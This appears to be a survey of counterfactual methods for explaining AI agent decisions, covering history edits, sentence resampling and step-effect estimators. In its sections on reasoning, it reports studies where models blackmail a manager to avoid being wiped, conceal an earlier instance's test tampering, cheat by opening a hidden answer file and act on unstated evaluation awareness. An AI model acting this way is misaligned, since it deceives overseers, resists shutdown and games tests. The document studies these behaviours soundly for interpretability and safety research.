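An agent's history contains its earlier actions, its messages and tool results, and any of these can influence what it does next. Pakhomov and Nijkamp divide edits to the history into four classes. For each class, the investigator restores the same executable state twice and continues once with the original history and once with the edited one.

- Repaired history: the investigator corrects an error in the record or substitutes a record without errors. The agent's note "refund approved" becomes "refund not allowed".
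- Change of source: the words stay the same but appear to come from someone else. The planted instruction arrives as a tool result instead of a customer's message.
- Length-matched filler: neutral or idealised content of the same length replaces part of the history.
- Injected error: the investigator inserts a mistake, an out-of-date value or a summary that the history did not contain.

### Invented cooperation and neutral replies

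*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) found that a long record of past conflict can stop language models from cooperating. In one experiment, two copies of a model played up to 500 rounds of a game in which each had to cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation earned each player 10 points and mutual defection 4, but defecting against a cooperator earned 20. The players could see the last 80 rounds. The researchers replaced the oldest 78 of these with invented rounds of mutual cooperation and kept the latest two. Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation rate rose from 6.9% to 97.4%. The record still covered 80 rounds, so its length can't explain the change.

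Llama-3.3-70B had the largest increase of the five models tested. The middle column below comes from a separate run in which the players could see only the last two rounds.

| Model | 80 real rounds | 2 real rounds only | 2 real and 78 invented rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.9% | 50.8% | 97.4% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 2.2% | 45.0% | 87.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.5% | 51.2% | 84.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.8% | 37.8% | 45.4% |
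| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4% | 28.7% | 36.3% |

For Llama-3.3-70B, hiding the old rounds produced about half of the increase, and adding invented cooperation produced the rest. The 97.4% therefore overstates how often the model would cooperate if it only forgot past defections. Pakhomov and Nijkamp list the study under length-matched filler, but it fits equally well under repaired history because the invented rounds record good behaviour.

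Replacing a message with neutral text is closer to deleting it. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used conversations in which a user reveals a task gradually over several messages. They replaced all the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", left the user's messages unchanged, and had the model write its final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations with five models, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 on a 0-to-1 scale.

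This edit also made the history much shorter. To control for this, the researchers repeated "Acknowledged" in 264 of the conversations until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. Scores rose by 0.068 with the long filler and 0.069 with the single word, so the shorter history did not cause the improvement.

The small average combines large effects in both directions. On tasks graded pass or fail, the edit turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Scores rose by 0.223 on function-calling tasks but fell by 0.133 on coding tasks, perhaps because the model had been building on its earlier drafts.

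Li and colleagues then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than when it received the whole task in one message. In 63.7% of these, at least one replacement raised the score. Some would have improved by luck, because the researchers had picked conversations that went badly and tried about six replacements in each. To control for this, they also reran the later turns with the original reply left in place, for 40 conversations with one model, Qwen3-14B. The edited versions scored 0.085 higher on average than the unedited reruns. Of 219 replacements, 57 improved the score, 35 lowered it and 127 made no difference.

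Another limitation is that the user's messages come from the original conversation. A user who asked a question and received only "Acknowledged" would probably have responded differently.

### The same claim from another source

Models are much more likely to point out a mistake when it seems to come from outside their own reasoning. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) inserted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning. They asked the model to check its reasoning and counted how often it explicitly rejected the claim. In other versions of the test, they repeated the claim word for word as a user's message, a tool result or an entry in the model's memory.

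The researchers tested 12 combinations of model and subject, with 30 problems in each. In 10 of the 12, at least one outside source raised the correction rate by a statistically significant amount. The significant increases ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. The largest was for Llama-3.3-70B on logic puzzles. The model never rejected the claim when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, but rejected it 93% of the time when a user appeared to repeat it.

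The edit added a copy of the claim and left the original in the model's reasoning, so the claim appeared twice. Repetition alone might draw attention to a claim, whatever its source. Chen and colleagues tested this by repeating the claim inside the reasoning, which raised the correction rate by only 6.7 points. They also separated the effect of setting the claim apart from the effect of naming a source. Qwen2.5-72B rejected the claim 16.7% of the time without a copy, 40% with a copy inside unlabelled tags, and 70% with a copy labelled as memory.

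The final answers barely changed, because models had often recalculated the correct result without mentioning the mistake. Scoring only the answers would therefore have shown little effect. The researchers chose problems on which the model had failed to correct the claim unprompted, so the increases may be smaller on ordinary problems.

The inserted claims are also injected errors, and their source affected whether models adopted them. On arithmetic problems it had previously solved, Qwen2.5-72B adopted a false claim about 83% of the time when the claim appeared in its own reasoning, but at most 3.3% of the time when it came from outside. An instruction to treat the memory as true raised the rate for outside claims to 70%. In the refund episode, the same sentence could therefore have very different effects depending on whether it appeared in the customer's message or in the agent's own notes.

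### Summaries in place of recent messages

Some software edits an agent's history in normal use by replacing old messages with a summary. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect at the 590 points in AppWorld episodes they had rebuilt by re-execution. From each point, they let the agent continue with two versions of its history. The fuller version kept the recent messages word for word, along with any earlier summary. The other replaced everything except the latest turn with a new summary. The researchers ran 4,640 continuations of up to five actions each.

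With the new summary, the agent's first action failed or was blocked more often, about one extra time in every nine continuations (0.108 per continuation). The agent also repeated more of its earlier calls, and this increase was larger at the second action than at the first. It seems to have lost track of where it was and then spent time finding out again.

In a separate test, Min and colleagues sampled the agent's next action 24 times under each of several histories, without executing any of the actions. They measured how much the action probabilities under each history differed from those under the complete history, on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference was 0.149 when the agent had the recent messages in full, 0.233 when it had a summary of them and 0.289 when it had neither. By this measure, the summary retained about 40% of the recent messages' influence.

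Five actions are too few to show whether a bad summary makes the task fail, because an agent in AppWorld can look up most things again. An average over 590 points also hides the differences between them. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) compared individual points and found that most summaries cause a little extra work, while a few do severe damage.

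### Resetting the environment

An agent's earlier mistakes also persist in the environment. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters in software maintenance. The researchers gave coding agents 100 sequences of related bugs, 304 in all, from 54 Python projects. In one condition, the agent had to fix each new bug in the code it had left after working on the previous ones. In the other, the researchers reset the code before each bug and applied the human developers' fixes for all the earlier ones. The agent began a new conversation for every bug in both conditions.

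Across seven models and three agent configurations, the agents fixed 58.9% of bugs in reset code and 36.5% in inherited code. The first bug in each sequence serves as a control because the agent has not yet changed anything, so the two conditions are identical. In the simplest configuration, the success rates on first bugs were 58.6% and 57.1%. By the third bug, GPT-5.5 fixed 75.9% in reset code and 28.2% in inherited code.

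In the simplest configuration, the agents failed to fix 663 later bugs in inherited code. They fixed 318 of these (48%) when the code was reset, and Jin and colleagues attribute those failures to the inherited code. The true share may be lower, because agents' results vary between attempts even when the code is the same. Where the researchers could trace the problem to a single file, the agent had usually changed too little earlier rather than too much. Some of these omissions were not really mistakes, since later tests can require changes that no earlier bug report mentioned.

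In a third condition, the agent worked in inherited code but kept its conversation from the earlier bugs. It fixed 36.9% of the bugs, almost the same as without the conversation, although GPT-5.5 benefited somewhat from keeping it.

### A repaired history in a damaged world

In those coding experiments, the agent's history was either accurate or missing, but a repaired history can also be false. Suppose an investigator restores the refund episode after step 3, when the customer already has the money, and edits the history so that the agent refused to pay. The history now records a refusal, while the database shows a payment. The agent could never have reached this situation by itself, because refusing would have prevented the payment. Pakhomov and Nijkamp call such a combination "off-support".

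If the agent looks up the order, it may report fraud, apologise for a technical fault or try to get the money back. The experiment measures how the record affects the agent's behaviour when the payment has already happened. It can't show what the agent would have done after a real refusal, or whether the episode would have ended well.

The resulting error can go in either direction. Suppose a coding agent breaks a file at step 10, then notices and repairs it at step 20. If an investigator removes the mistake from the agent's history but leaves the file broken, the agent has no reason to check the file and may fail the task. The investigator might then conclude that avoiding the mistake would have made things worse. If the investigator instead edits the history to show that all tests passed, the agent may stop and report success. An investigator who relies on that report will think the edit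 worked, although the code is still broken.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp give two ways to measure the full effect of a mistake. The investigator can go back to before it happened and force the correct action, so that the history and the environment develop together from there, or repair both at the later step, for example by removing the payment from the database and from the agent's record. The second way is harder, because the investigator also has to find and correct everything that followed from the mistake.

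Editing the history alone is safe if the mistake has not yet changed anything else. At step 2 of the refund episode, the agent has only written down a decision, so an investigator can replace it without creating a contradiction. The games and arithmetic problems above had no files or databases that could contradict an edited record. If an agent that uses tools misreads a file, the investigator can edit the history alone as long as the agent has only kept reading since then, but if it has changed code because of the misreading, the code needs repairing too.

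## Resampling the written reasoning before an action

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act. The refund agent might write a hundred sentences between reading the customer's message and deciding to pay, and rerunning the whole step can't show which sentences affected the decision. Investigators therefore apply the same procedure to individual sentences. They cut the reasoning just before one sentence, have the model continue from there many times, and compare the results with continuations that keep the sentence.

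Reading the reasoning is a poor substitute for resampling it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle et al., 2026) compares two similar remarks in one model's solution to a geometry problem. "Maybe I made an error in the problem setup" left the model's chance of reaching its final answer unchanged, while "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A" raised it from about 52% to 94% because it led the model to get a sign wrong. Other language models asked to pick out the influential passages beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score that measurement noise allowed.

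### Counterfactual importance

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues developed the method on mathematics problems in *Thought Anchors* (2025). They chose ten problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

Bogdan and colleagues measured how much each sentence matters by letting the model finish its reasoning 100 times from each point in its reasoning. Earlier researchers had instead interrupted a model after each sentence and made it answer at once. Calculations score highest by that earlier measure, while a sentence that sets out a plan scores low if the model hasn't yet carried the plan out, even when everything later depends on it.

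For a sentence S_i, let A be the outcome when the model continues after S_i, and A′ the outcome when it writes some other sentence T_i in that place. The counterfactual importance of S_i is

importance(S_i) = D_KL[ p(A′ | T_i ≉ S_i) ‖ p(A) ].

The condition T_i ≉ S_i leaves out draws in which the model wrote much the same sentence again. A separate model scores how close two sentences are in meaning, and a pair counts as different if its score is below the median for the dataset. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

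D_KL[P ‖ Q] = Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) ).

The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical. If an agent blackmails someone in 80% of continuations with a sentence and 50% without it, the divergence is 0.22. If the rate without it is 77%, the divergence is 0.003. The divergence is never negative, so an investigator can't tell from it whether the sentence made blackmail more or less likely.

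Sentences that made a plan, or that expressed doubt and backtracked, scored higher than sentences that did calculations. This makes sense if the plan largely determines the calculations, since a model will usually redo a calculation that is removed.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured how individual reasoning steps affect the model's immediate answer. They slightly changed the numbers in one step and measured the change in the probability of the original answer, once with the earlier steps intact and once with those altered too. The step's score is the average size of the two changes. In Kimi-K2.6, a large open-weight model, more than 30% of steps on a set of competition problems scored 0.005 or less, and the researchers call such steps decorative. In Nemotron3-Super-120B, another open-weight model, deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps on the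 same kind of problem reduced accuracy only slightly. A low-scoring step could still influence reasoning that the model had yet to write.

### Ideas that come back

Replacing one sentence often has little effect because the model writes the same idea again a few lines later. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) illustrates that written reasoning is robust to small edits. Deleting single steps, paraphrasing them and replacing them with filler gave highly correlated results, which the paper attributes to redundancy, since the model can recover the answer from other steps.

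Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, deal with this by following the idea through the text. They resample from the chosen sentence and search the new continuation for the sentence closest to it in meaning. If the two are similar enough, the idea has returned, so they resample again from the place where it reappeared. The number of rounds the idea survives is its resilience. They then define a stricter measure, counterfactual++ importance, which uses only continuations where the idea never returns:

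importance++(S_i) = D_KL[ p(A′ | T_j ≉ S_i for all j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) ].

### Blackmail in a simulated inbox

Macar and colleagues applied these measures to a scenario that Lynch and colleagues designed in 2025. The model plays Alex, an AI assistant at a consulting firm, and learns from company emails that a manager named Kyle will wipe it at 5 p.m. and is having an affair. In some runs, the model threatens to expose the affair unless Kyle cancels the wipe.

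The researchers used four open-weight models: a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, Qwen3-235B, a Llama-based Nemotron model and DeepSeek R1. For each, they collected 20 pieces of reasoning that ended in blackmail and ran 100 continuations per sentence. A judge model sorted the responses into six classes, from acceptance of the shutdown to explicit blackmail. It also labelled the sentences by function, such as assessing the situation, finding leverage, making a plan or expressing self-preservation ("My primary goal is survival").

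All types of sentence scored about the same under the original measure, but the stricter measure separated them. Self-preservation sentences had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after roughly one to four rounds. Keeping the self-preservation idea out altogether had an effect of only about 0.001 to 0.003, comparable to blackmail falling from 80% to 78% or 77%. That is too small to tell from zero at any one sentence, because two batches of 100 continuations with identical probabilities would differ by about 0.01 on average by chance, even with only two possible outcomes.

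Sentences that made a plan, such as one proposing to email Kyle a threat, were harder to remove and had larger effects. The larger effects follow partly from the definition, because the model is unlikely to end by threatening Kyle if no sentence resembling "threaten Kyle" may appear anywhere in the remaining reasoning. The same argument doesn't apply to sentences about self-preservation, because a model can plan blackmail without mentioning its own survival.

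### Sentences the model would have written itself

An investigator can also insert a sentence, for instance to test whether expressing doubt prevents the blackmail. Macar and colleagues call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have written it at that point, and off-policy if not. To make an on-policy edit, they sampled many candidate sentences from the model at the chosen position and kept those with the intended meaning. They compared these with off-policy sentences that were handwritten, taken from other models' reasoning, or written by the same model in a different context. The inserted sentences expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns, considered consequences or alternatives, marked a pause, or questioned the approach.

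Off-policy sentences barely changed how often the models blackmailed someone or, in a second scenario, exposed private information as whistleblowers. On-policy sentences had larger effects, and some eliminated the behaviour completely. The pattern was similar when the researchers chose positions at random instead of picking the most influential ones. The table gives the share of insertions that the model ignored in the text immediately afterwards.

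| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled at the same point | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| Same model, different context | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |

In mathematics the order was reversed, and models ignored handwritten sentences least often. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context than a remark about strategy does.

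In slides for a conference talk on the work, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) explain the weak off-policy effects as error correction, in which the model treats the foreign sentence as "not me" or "not relevant" and carries on. Wording could also account for some of the difference. A typical handwritten insertion, "Actually, I'm not sure about this", would fit anywhere, whereas one resampled sentence, "However, that's speculative", came directly after a far-fetched plan and applied to it. Off-policy edits can also have strong effects. The invented rounds of cooperation in Liu and colleagues' game experiments drastically changed the players' behaviour, but unlike a sentence of doubt, they changed the apparent facts of the game.

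### Contradicting an agent's reasoning

*Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) uses off-policy edits to test whether an agent's stated reasoning produces its answers. A second model rewrites one step of the reasoning to contradict the original. The agent, built on GPT-4o, continues from the edited step, and a judge model scores the similarity S between the old and new answers from 0 to 1. The faithfulness score is 1 − S. A strong contradiction that leaves the answer almost unchanged counts as a violation.

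The violation rate was 96% on science questions, 92% on general knowledge and 20% on mathematics. In one case, the agent had to start from the premise that humans had not caused global warming, and it still gave nearly the same answer as before. Khanzadeh calls such reasoning "Reasoning Theater" and concludes that the answers come from knowledge already stored in the model.

The experiment doesn't establish this, because Khanzadeh also reports that the agent often spotted the contradiction in a later step and returned to its usual answer. An agent that finds and corrects a planted falsehood is using its written reasoning, yet it receives the lowest score. Khanzadeh altered only the first step, which left the agent the most steps in which to recover. The sample size is also unclear. The paper mentions both 500 questions and 30 audited pieces of reasoning, and 30 pieces with one edit each are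 too few to produce those three percentages. The agent also answered questions without using tools, so the results are weak evidence about longer episodes.

### Influences that the reasoning never mentions

Sometimes the cause of a decision doesn't appear in the reasoning. Macar and colleagues studied this using multiple-choice questions that included a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They selected 40 questions on which the hint made a 14-billion-parameter model at least ten percentage points more likely to choose the wrong answer. For each question, they found one piece of reasoning that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

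They then removed the hint from the prompt, gave the model the first sentence of the hinted reasoning, and sampled 100 continuations. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The design resembles activation patching, with text in place of activations. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as sentences were added, without a jump at any one of them. The hint seems to have biased many small choices about which facts to recall and when to reconsider. For instance, the word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint.

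Some of the rise would happen without any hint, because reasoning that ends in answer B will push a model towards B whatever prompted it. The last sentences may already state the answer. Comparing the hinted reasoning with unhinted reasoning that reached the same wrong answer would show how much the hint contributed.

Macar and colleagues also looked for hidden bias in hiring. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates for an IT job, based on eight résumés with names that suggested different genders and ethnicities. The researchers generated 500 pieces of reasoning for each résumé and name, ran only one continuation from each sentence, and averaged the effects over groups of similar sentences. For one candidate, sentences noting that he was bilingual lowered the chance of an interview by 5.9 percentage points. For another, sentences reminding the model that it was only deciding whether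 to interview him raised the chance by 7.5 points.

This experiment also shows that counting how often a sentence precedes an outcome doesn't measure the sentence's effect on it. "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time but had almost no effect on the decision, because the earlier reasoning had already determined it.

The model tended to write favourable sentences more often about Black women than about white men, although the correlation was modest (0.25). In a separate regression, the choice of sentences accounted for an average of 77.5% of the gap in interview decisions between these two groups. The regression used no resampling, so that figure shows only an association.

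### A small effect and a hidden motive

The blackmail experiment shows that sentences about self-preservation had little influence on the decision, but the models may still have had a motive to preserve themselves. Both sets of continuations came from the same model reading the same emails. If those emails made the model try to avoid the wipe in every run, the motive was present with or without the sentence, and comparing the two sets could not reveal its effect. As with resampling an action, the method only finds causes that vary from draw to draw.

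An outcome may also be nearly settled before the reasoning begins. Du and colleagues often found this in mathematics. The share of responses whose chance of ending correctly was above 50% from the first passage onward rose from 24% to 61% when they turned on a small Qwen3 model's extended reasoning mode. In such a response, most sentences can't raise the chance of success by much, even if they look relevant.

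Macar and colleagues accept that their null result isn't definitive. They still regard it as evidence, because a model facing a complicated decision usually has to write down its goals to work with them. The 2026 conference abstract for *Thought Branches* describes the self-preservation sentences as "not a meaningful driver of blackmail". Readers could easily mistake this conclusion about the sentences for one about the self-preservation motive itself.

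Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, tested the inference on models they had trained to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) more often when a task looked like a test. They then resampled the reasoning until no detectable mention of being tested remained. The main model still used type hints more often in test-like tasks, by 7.0 percentage points, and a smaller model did so by 65.3 points. The result shows that a cause can still affect behavior after every detectable mention of it is removed. Because the researchers trained the habit in deliberately, it does not show that this happened in the blackmail experiment.

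In other cases, the sentences do seem to affect the model's behavior. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes conflicting results on models that write about being tested. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that such statements had little effect on several open-weight models, while Aranguri and Bloom found that the statements made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests on one safety benchmark. A result for one model and scenario is therefore weak evidence about others.

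### When tool calls follow the reasoning

In the blackmail experiment, cutting the text at a sentence was enough to restore the state at that point, because there was no separate environment. The prompt contained all the emails, and the threat was text passed to a judge model, never sent as an email.

Resampling still works for an agent with tools if the investigator only wants to predict its next action. If the investigator wants to measure how the episode ends, each continuation needs its own copy of the executable state from just before that action. At 100 continuations for each of 144 sentences, a single decision requires 14,400 copies. A system such as DeltaBox can make the copies quickly, but the agent still has to finish 14,400 episodes.

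In a long episode, an idea also has more ways to return. The agent may save it in a file or read it again in a tool result. If the refund agent rereads the customer's message, it sees the planted instruction again, however often the investigator has resampled it out of the reasoning. A resilience score for a whole episode would therefore have to cover all later steps. Some agent software discards the reasoning after each action, though, so a sentence can affect later steps only through the action it led to. If a model's developer hides its full reasoning, outside investigators can't restart from the middle of it and have to resample the whole action.

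*Why Did My Model Do That?*, by Singh, Kroiz and colleagues, applies sentence resampling to episodes with tools. In one, DeepSeek R1 takes a maths test and finds a note, apparently from an earlier instance of itself. According to the note, that instance made the test too easy so that nobody could properly assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. Asked afterwards whether it had noticed anything suspicious, R1 concealed the tampering in 46.9% of runs. When the researchers repeatedly resampled R1's reasoning to remove any sentence about the earlier instance, the rate fell to 33.0%. When they instead changed the note to attribute the tampering to a whistleblowing developer, it fell to 7.4%. The sentences thus contributed to the deception, but the identity of the note's author seems to have influenced R1 in other ways.

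They also scored individual sentences by running 50 continuations from just before and just after each one. The sentence "However, the previous instance already did the tampering" raised the chance of concealment by about 21 percentage points. They scored sentences in only two pieces of reasoning, so it isn't clear how typical this one is.

In another episode, Kimi K2 Thinking had to find a secret number by querying a program that gave the wrong direction 30% of the time. The program's code reveals which file contains the number, and the model cheated by opening that file in 76.8% of runs. Its reasoning before the first tool call often exceeded 300 paragraphs. Singh and colleagues resampled two examples at every tenth paragraph. In one, the chance of cheating stayed high from the start, while in the other it was near zero by paragraph 30.

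Even the opening paragraph affected how often the model cheated. The researchers wrote two openings in the model's own style, and the model cheated in 96 of 147 continuations from one and 63 of 167 from the other. Across many runs, the model cheated more when its early reasoning dwelt on the rules and on how its answer would be graded. The model typically first mentions cheating 88% of the way through, so a search for the decisive sentence near that point would miss this early influence.

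Sentence resampling was less useful in a third episode, where Kimi K2.5 had to improve a funding email after reading that the main client used the company's product for mass surveillance. Singh and colleagues tried the method briefly and "did not find promising results". By changing the documents the agent read, they learned much more about why it disclosed the surveillance.

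## Measuring the effect of one step

A step's effect is a change in the probability of a bad outcome, so measuring it takes repeated runs. The result also depends on what the investigator compares those runs with and on whether the later steps use new random draws.

### The basic estimate

Shah's Causal Agent Replay estimates the effect of step k as follows:

1. Keep every step before k as it was in the original run.
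2. Draw the action at step k again from the same model.
3. Let the agent continue to the end and score the outcome.
4. Repeat this K times, and subtract the original outcome from the average.

In the refund episode, the original outcome is 1 because the customer got the money. If 59 of 100 continuations from step 2 also end in a refund, the estimated effect is 0.59 − 1 = −0.41. Shah reports a confidence interval with each estimate, using the bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by repeatedly drawing new samples from the results.

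Mahale calls the quantity behind this estimate the marginal total effect:

TE_marg(k) = E[ Y | do(a_k = a′_k), new u_{>k} ] − y_fact.

Here a′_k is the newly drawn action, u_{>k} stands for the random draws at all later steps, and y_fact is the outcome of the original run. The effect is total because later steps may respond to the change, and marginal because it averages over new draws at those steps.

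In the refund example, the harmless order lookup scores −0.41, the same as the decision to refund, because the agent also makes that decision again in those new draws. The size of the effect therefore doesn't show which step is the cause.

Shah's solution is to look for the point of commitment, the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. The effects of the four steps in the refund example are −0.41, −0.41, −0.01 and 0. With 100 continuations per step, the −0.01 is usually too small to detect, so the point of commitment is usually step 2, the decision. Up to that step, the agent can still avoid failure by deciding again.

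Common random numbers are another solution. The investigator resamples step k but makes every later step reuse its original random draw:

TE_crn(k) = E[ Y | do(a_k = a′_k), u_{>k} = u_{>k}^fact ] − y_fact.

If the agent looks up the order again and gets the same information, it reuses the random draw that led it to refund. It issues the refund as before, so the lookup's effect is zero. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) describes reusing draws as a standard way to reduce noise when comparing simulations. In an agent's episode, reusing draws also changes which steps appear to matter.

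### A four-step chain

Mahale compared the two effects in a small artificial episode. It has four steps, numbered 0 to 3, and each action is either 0 or 1:

- step 0 is a coin toss that affects nothing;
- step 1, a retrieval, is also a coin toss;
- step 2 is another coin toss that affects nothing;
- step 3, a tool call, copies the retrieval with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise does the opposite.

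The outcome is y = w·a_1 + (1 − w)·a_3, with w = 0.5, so the retrieval affects it both directly and through the tool call. In the run that Mahale analyses, the retrieval and the tool call were both 1, so y = 1.

| Step | Role | Marginal total effect | Effect with common random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | inert | −0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | decisive retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 2 | inert | −0.05 | 0 |
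| 3 | tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Resampling step 0 with new draws also resamples the retrieval, which is then 0 half the time, and the average outcome falls from 1 to 0.5. Resampling the retrieval itself has the same result, so both steps score −0.50. Mahale proves that these two scores are equal in every possible run of the chain, so more continuations can't separate them. Steps 2 and 3 also tie, because resampling either one leaves the retrieval at 1, the tool call contradicts it 10% of the time, and the average outcome is 0.95.

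With common random numbers, resampling an inert step changes nothing later on, so its measured effect is exactly zero. But a step with a measured effect of zero may still have mattered. In about one run in ten, the original random draw makes the tool call do the opposite of the retrieval. If the investigator resamples the retrieval and reuses that draw, the tool call again does the opposite. One of the two is always 1 and the other 0, so the outcome is 0.5 whatever the retrieval was. The retrieval's measured effect is therefore exactly zero, even though it is the decisive step and changing it while holding the tool call fixed would move the outcome by 0.25 on average.

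This exact cancellation happens only when w is 0.5. Mahale tried five other values and found no exact zeros for the retrieval, but the problem doesn't disappear entirely. With w = 0.4, the retrieval's effect in these runs is only 0.1 in size, compared with 0.5 in the other runs.

Mahale also compared Shah's rule with choosing the step that has the largest effect under common random numbers. Over 60 random runs of the chain, Shah's rule selected the tool call every time, while the other rule selected the retrieval 52 times. The formulas imply that in the remaining eight runs the tool call contradicted the retrieval, so the retrieval scored zero and both rules selected the tool call.

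Both rules are correct, but they answer different questions. Shah's rule finds the last step at which the outcome could still change, which is where an investigator might place a final safety check. To decide which choice to correct, an investigator needs common random numbers, which keep all other randomness the same and so show which step's own action made the difference.

Both frameworks have been validated only on synthetic models. Shah used a three-step model whose middle step decides the outcome, and the rule found that step. Mahale's tests all use chains like the one above. These tests confirm that the estimators are mathematically correct, but not that the estimators work on real agents, which have longer episodes and less regular outcomes. Mahale designed an experiment on a live system but didn't have access to one.

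### Reusing a language model's random draws

Common random numbers are harder to apply to a language model than to a chain of coin tosses. An edit changes the model's context and therefore its next-token probabilities, so the same random draw can produce a different token.

Suppose three possible tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the original run, and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 after an edit. A common way to sample is to lay the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1 and pick a random number in that range. The number 0.45 selects the first token in the original run but the second after the edit. If both runs use the same random number, they select the same token 80% of the time. Maximal coupling raises this to 90%, the most these probabilities allow, but it requires the full probabilities from both runs at every token.

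The gap can be much larger with a realistic vocabulary. Mahale tested artificial distributions in which 18% of the probability had moved to other tokens. Maximal coupling chose the same token 82% of the time whatever the size of the vocabulary. When the random number was reused instead, the rate fell from 63% with 32 tokens to 0.4% with 100,000. Even with maximal coupling, a 20-token message would match in full only about 2% of the time if the probabilities differed this much at every token, although the agent might reach the same decision in other words.

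The edited run may also have more or fewer steps than the original, so Mahale ties each random draw to a particular step. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* proposes a similar solution for epidemic simulations, where one extra infection can otherwise change the random numbers used for unrelated events. With hosted models, investigators usually can't control the draws.

### Repeating the original action

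Another way to avoid the confound is to use a baseline other than the original outcome, which may have been luck. If an agent that solves a task 40% of the time happens to fail, resampling its first step gives an apparent effect of 0.40, even if nothing was wrong with that step.

A placebo replay restores the same state and repeats the agent's original action, as a control for replays that try a different action. Both kinds of replay have new random draws at the later steps, so luck at those steps cancels out on average. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, 2026) used this control, comparing the success rate of the rerun original action with the average for four alternative actions.

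A placebo replay distinguishes the inert and decisive steps in Mahale's chain without sharing random draws. Repeating step 0 and resampling it both give an average outcome of 0.5, so its effect is zero. Repeating the original retrieval gives an average of 0.95 and resampling it gives 0.5, so its effect is 0.45. This effect remains even in the runs where common random numbers give the retrieval an effect of zero, because the comparison doesn't involve the original outcome.

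Shen and colleagues measure something similar when they compare an agent's chance of success just before and just after a step. If the tools always return the same results, the control requires little extra computation, because the continuations that start after step 6 serve both as the placebo for step 6 and as the resampling runs for step 7.

These comparisons measure the agent's average prospects. A claim about one particular episode still requires common random numbers.

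### Steps that the agent always takes the same way

Resampling can miss a decisive step because it finds only causes that vary from draw to draw. Mahale set q to 1, so that the tool call always copied the retrieval. Every resampled tool call was then identical to the original, and the tool call's measured effect was exactly zero, even though it still determined half of the outcome. An investigator could wrongly conclude that the step was irrelevant, when the experiment never changed it.

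Mahale therefore recommends reporting each effect with its change rate, which is the share of draws in which the new action differs from the original. A zero effect is informative only if the action changed. In the refund example, the change rate of the tool call is 1%, so the agent would act differently in about one of 100 continuations.

He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, automatically check whether the agent's next action varies. They sample the action several times, group the samples by tool and by target, such as the file it opens, and compute the entropy of the groups, −Σ p(c) ln p(c), where p(c) is the share of samples in group c. If the entropy is zero, meaning all the samples fall into one group, they force a different action, run it in the real environment, and let the agent continue from the result.

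Forcing an action can reveal an effect that resampling misses, but it measures what happens after a choice that the unedited agent would rarely or never make.

### How many continuations are enough

A handful of continuations can rule out very little. If none of K continuations ends badly, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions, is

3.84 / (K + 3.84).

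If none of five continuations ends badly, the true rate of bad outcomes could still be as high as 43%, whereas with none of 100 the upper limit is about 4%. Estimates are less precise for rates in the middle of the range. If 50 of 100 continuations end badly, the interval runs from 40% to 60%. A comparison with a placebo replay is even less precise because both rates are estimates. With 100 runs of each kind and rates near 50%, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 percentage points.

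The number of agent steps needed to resample every step grows roughly with the square of the episode's length. Suppose an episode has T steps and every continuation also ends at step T. A continuation from step 1 then runs T steps, one from step 2 runs T − 1, and so on, so resampling every step K times takes K × T(T + 1)/2 agent steps. The table shows the total for a 66-step episode.

| Continuations per step | Upper limit if none ends badly | Agent steps for the whole episode |
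|---|---|---|
| 5 | 43% | 11,055 |
| 20 | 16% | 44,220 |
| 100 | 4% | 221,100 |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 2,211,000 |

Doubling an episode's length roughly quadruples the number of agent steps needed to run continuations from every step. *LongRCA Bench* (2026), a collection of long agent trajectories, contains tasks with median lengths from 51 to 257.5 recorded steps. For a 257-step episode, running 100 continuations from each step would take about 3.3 million agent steps.

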